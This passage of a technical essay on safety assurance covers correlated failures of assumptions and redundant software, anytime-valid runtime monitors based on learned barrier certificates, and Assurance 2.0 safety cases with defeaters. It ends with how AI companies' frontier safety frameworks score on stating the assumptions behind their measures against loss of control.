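Multiplying the confidences treats the two assumptions as failing independently. Ruchkin and colleagues call this premise conservative unless the assumptions share a cause of failure, but the effect of a shared cause depends on whether the proof needs both assumptions or only one.

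Suppose each of two assumptions fails 2% of the time. If the proof needs both and they fail independently, it applies 96.04% of the time. If a shared cause always makes them fail together, it applies 98% of the time, so assuming independence was too cautious. If the proof needs only one of them, independent failures would remove both 0.04% of the time, but the shared cause removes both 2% of the time, which is fifty times as often.

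Both of Ruchkin and colleagues' test systems needed two assumptions to hold at once, so a shared cause of failure would not by itself have made the product of the two confidences too high. The product is too high if each assumption tends to fail when the other holds. With confidences of 0.6 and 0.7, the product is 0.42, but the true chance that both hold could be as low as 0.30. A designer who doesn't know how the assumptions depend on each other can use this lower bound, which is 1 minus the sum of the doubts, 0.4 and 0.3.

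Adding up the monitors' doubts is safe only if each monitor's confidence is correct. A shared cause, such as a faulty gauge that both use, can make both wrong.

Dependence is more dangerous in backup systems, because they are supposed to work when the main system fails. Butler and Finelli consider three programs written by separate teams for the same task, with a vote to settle disagreements. Suppose each program runs once per second and fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, the probability that two or more programs fail together is about one in 100 million per hour. Without independence, the hourly probability could be anything from zero to about 1%.

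Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs to test whether the versions failed independently. They failed together much more often than they would have by chance. Separate housings and power supplies make independence plausible for hardware faults. But Butler and Finelli point out that software faults come from human reasoning, and different people can make the same mistake.

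Testing can't rule out a rare shared fault either. Suppose each of three programs fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. An engineer who inferred independence from that test would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 300.

### Alarms that stay valid at every check

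Operators usually check a monitor many times. An ordinary statistical test with a 5% false alarm rate guarantees that rate only for a single check, made at a time chosen in advance. If the operator repeats the test after every step, a false alarm becomes much more likely.

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem for systems with random behaviour. The monitor checks a barrier function B learned from data. Unlike the function h used earlier, B is high when the system is in danger. It is never negative, it is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and its expected value must never rise from one step to the next. If B meets these conditions, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state from a state x is at most B(x).

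The monitor bets against the last condition, much as B-PAC bets on its cut-offs. Its wealth M starts at 1, and after each step the monitor multiplies it by

1 + λ · (B(next) − B(now)).

The monitor sets λ before the step, keeping it small enough that M can't become negative. The alarm goes off when M reaches 20. If the condition holds, the chance of an alarm during an episode is at most 5%, however often the operator checks.

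The guarantee limits false alarms, but not the delay before a true alarm. Suppose B starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.05 per step, so it reaches 1 after 18 steps. If λ is 5, M grows by 25% per step and passes 20 at step 14. If λ is 2, M grows by 10% per step and passes 20 only at step 32, which may be long after the harm.

The alarm means the data contradict the certificate, not that the system is about to become unsafe. The 5% limit on false alarms applies to each episode separately, so 100 episodes with a valid certificate can produce up to five false alarms on average. In a test on a model that turns images and instructions into robot movements, Cao and colleagues combined the monitors with a preset intervention. The combination reduced the number of unsafe runs and took an average of 0.43 milliseconds per step.

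### Recording assumptions and doubts in a safety case

A monitor covers only the assumptions that someone has written down. Engineers record them in a safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a strict version called Assurance 2.0, in which each claim is supported by smaller claims and ultimately by evidence. The smaller claims must together logically imply the larger one, so any missing assumption leaves a visible gap in the argument.

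For the tank, the top claim could be "the tank will not burst before the next inspection". It would depend on claims about the gauge, the largest rise, the stopping surge and the walls. The case would also separate measurements from the claims the proof uses. For example, the gauge may have been within 2 of the reference at ten test pressures, but the proof uses the claim that it will stay within 5 until the next inspection. Inferring that claim from the measurements requires a theory of how gauges age.

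Bloomfield and Rushby also ask whether the evidence would look the same if the claim were false. A steady reading while the machine is off is just as likely from a stuck gauge as from a working one, so it doesn't help tell them apart. A reading that rises by 4 after a run rules out a stuck gauge, but not a gauge that is always off by the same amount.

Anyone can record a doubt about any part of the case, such as "the gauge may stick between inspections". Assurance 2.0 calls these doubts defeaters. The case's authors must refute each one or accept it as a remaining risk before the case is complete. Refuted doubts stay in the record so later reviewers can see how they were answered. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* notes that assigning probabilities to doubts can show developers which ones matter most. In the earlier example with doubts of 2%, 1%, 0.5% and 3%, the doubt about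 stationarity makes up almost half of the total, so the engineer should look for better evidence there first.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept an argument only if they can't conceive of any new information that would change their judgement. This standard is demanding, but it depends on what people can imagine. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend independent reviewers and "counter-cases", which argue that the system is unsafe. These can find doubts that the authors missed, but not ones that nobody could have thought of yet.

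Bloomfield and Rushby apply the same standard to AI. They say that the usual tests of AI models, such as red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, give very low confidence. They see the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues as an exception, but find that it explicitly covers only three of the eight steps in critical-systems engineering: modelling the environment, stating safety requirements and verifying the system. It leaves out the search for hazards, the check that the requirements cover them, and the safety case itself. They consider these the most important steps and the most likely to fail.

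### What AI companies say about their assumptions

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria. One criterion is whether a company states the assumptions that must hold for its measures against loss of control to work. Ten of the twelve scored 10% or less. Google DeepMind scored highest, with 50%. It acknowledged that such measures depend on assumptions, for example about how a model tends to behave, but did not spell them out for specific measures.

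The companies did little better on stationarity. Ten of them also scored 10% or less on monitoring changes outside their models that affect the risk, such as attackers becoming more skilled. A safeguard that was strong enough when the company tested it may then become too weak, even if the model stays the same.

Stelling and colleagues assessed only the frameworks, so they would have missed any assumptions that a company states in other documents or checks internally. The scores measure whether a framework addresses a topic, not whether its assumptions are true. Some of the frameworks have since changed, including Anthropic's, which was scored on its May 2025 version.
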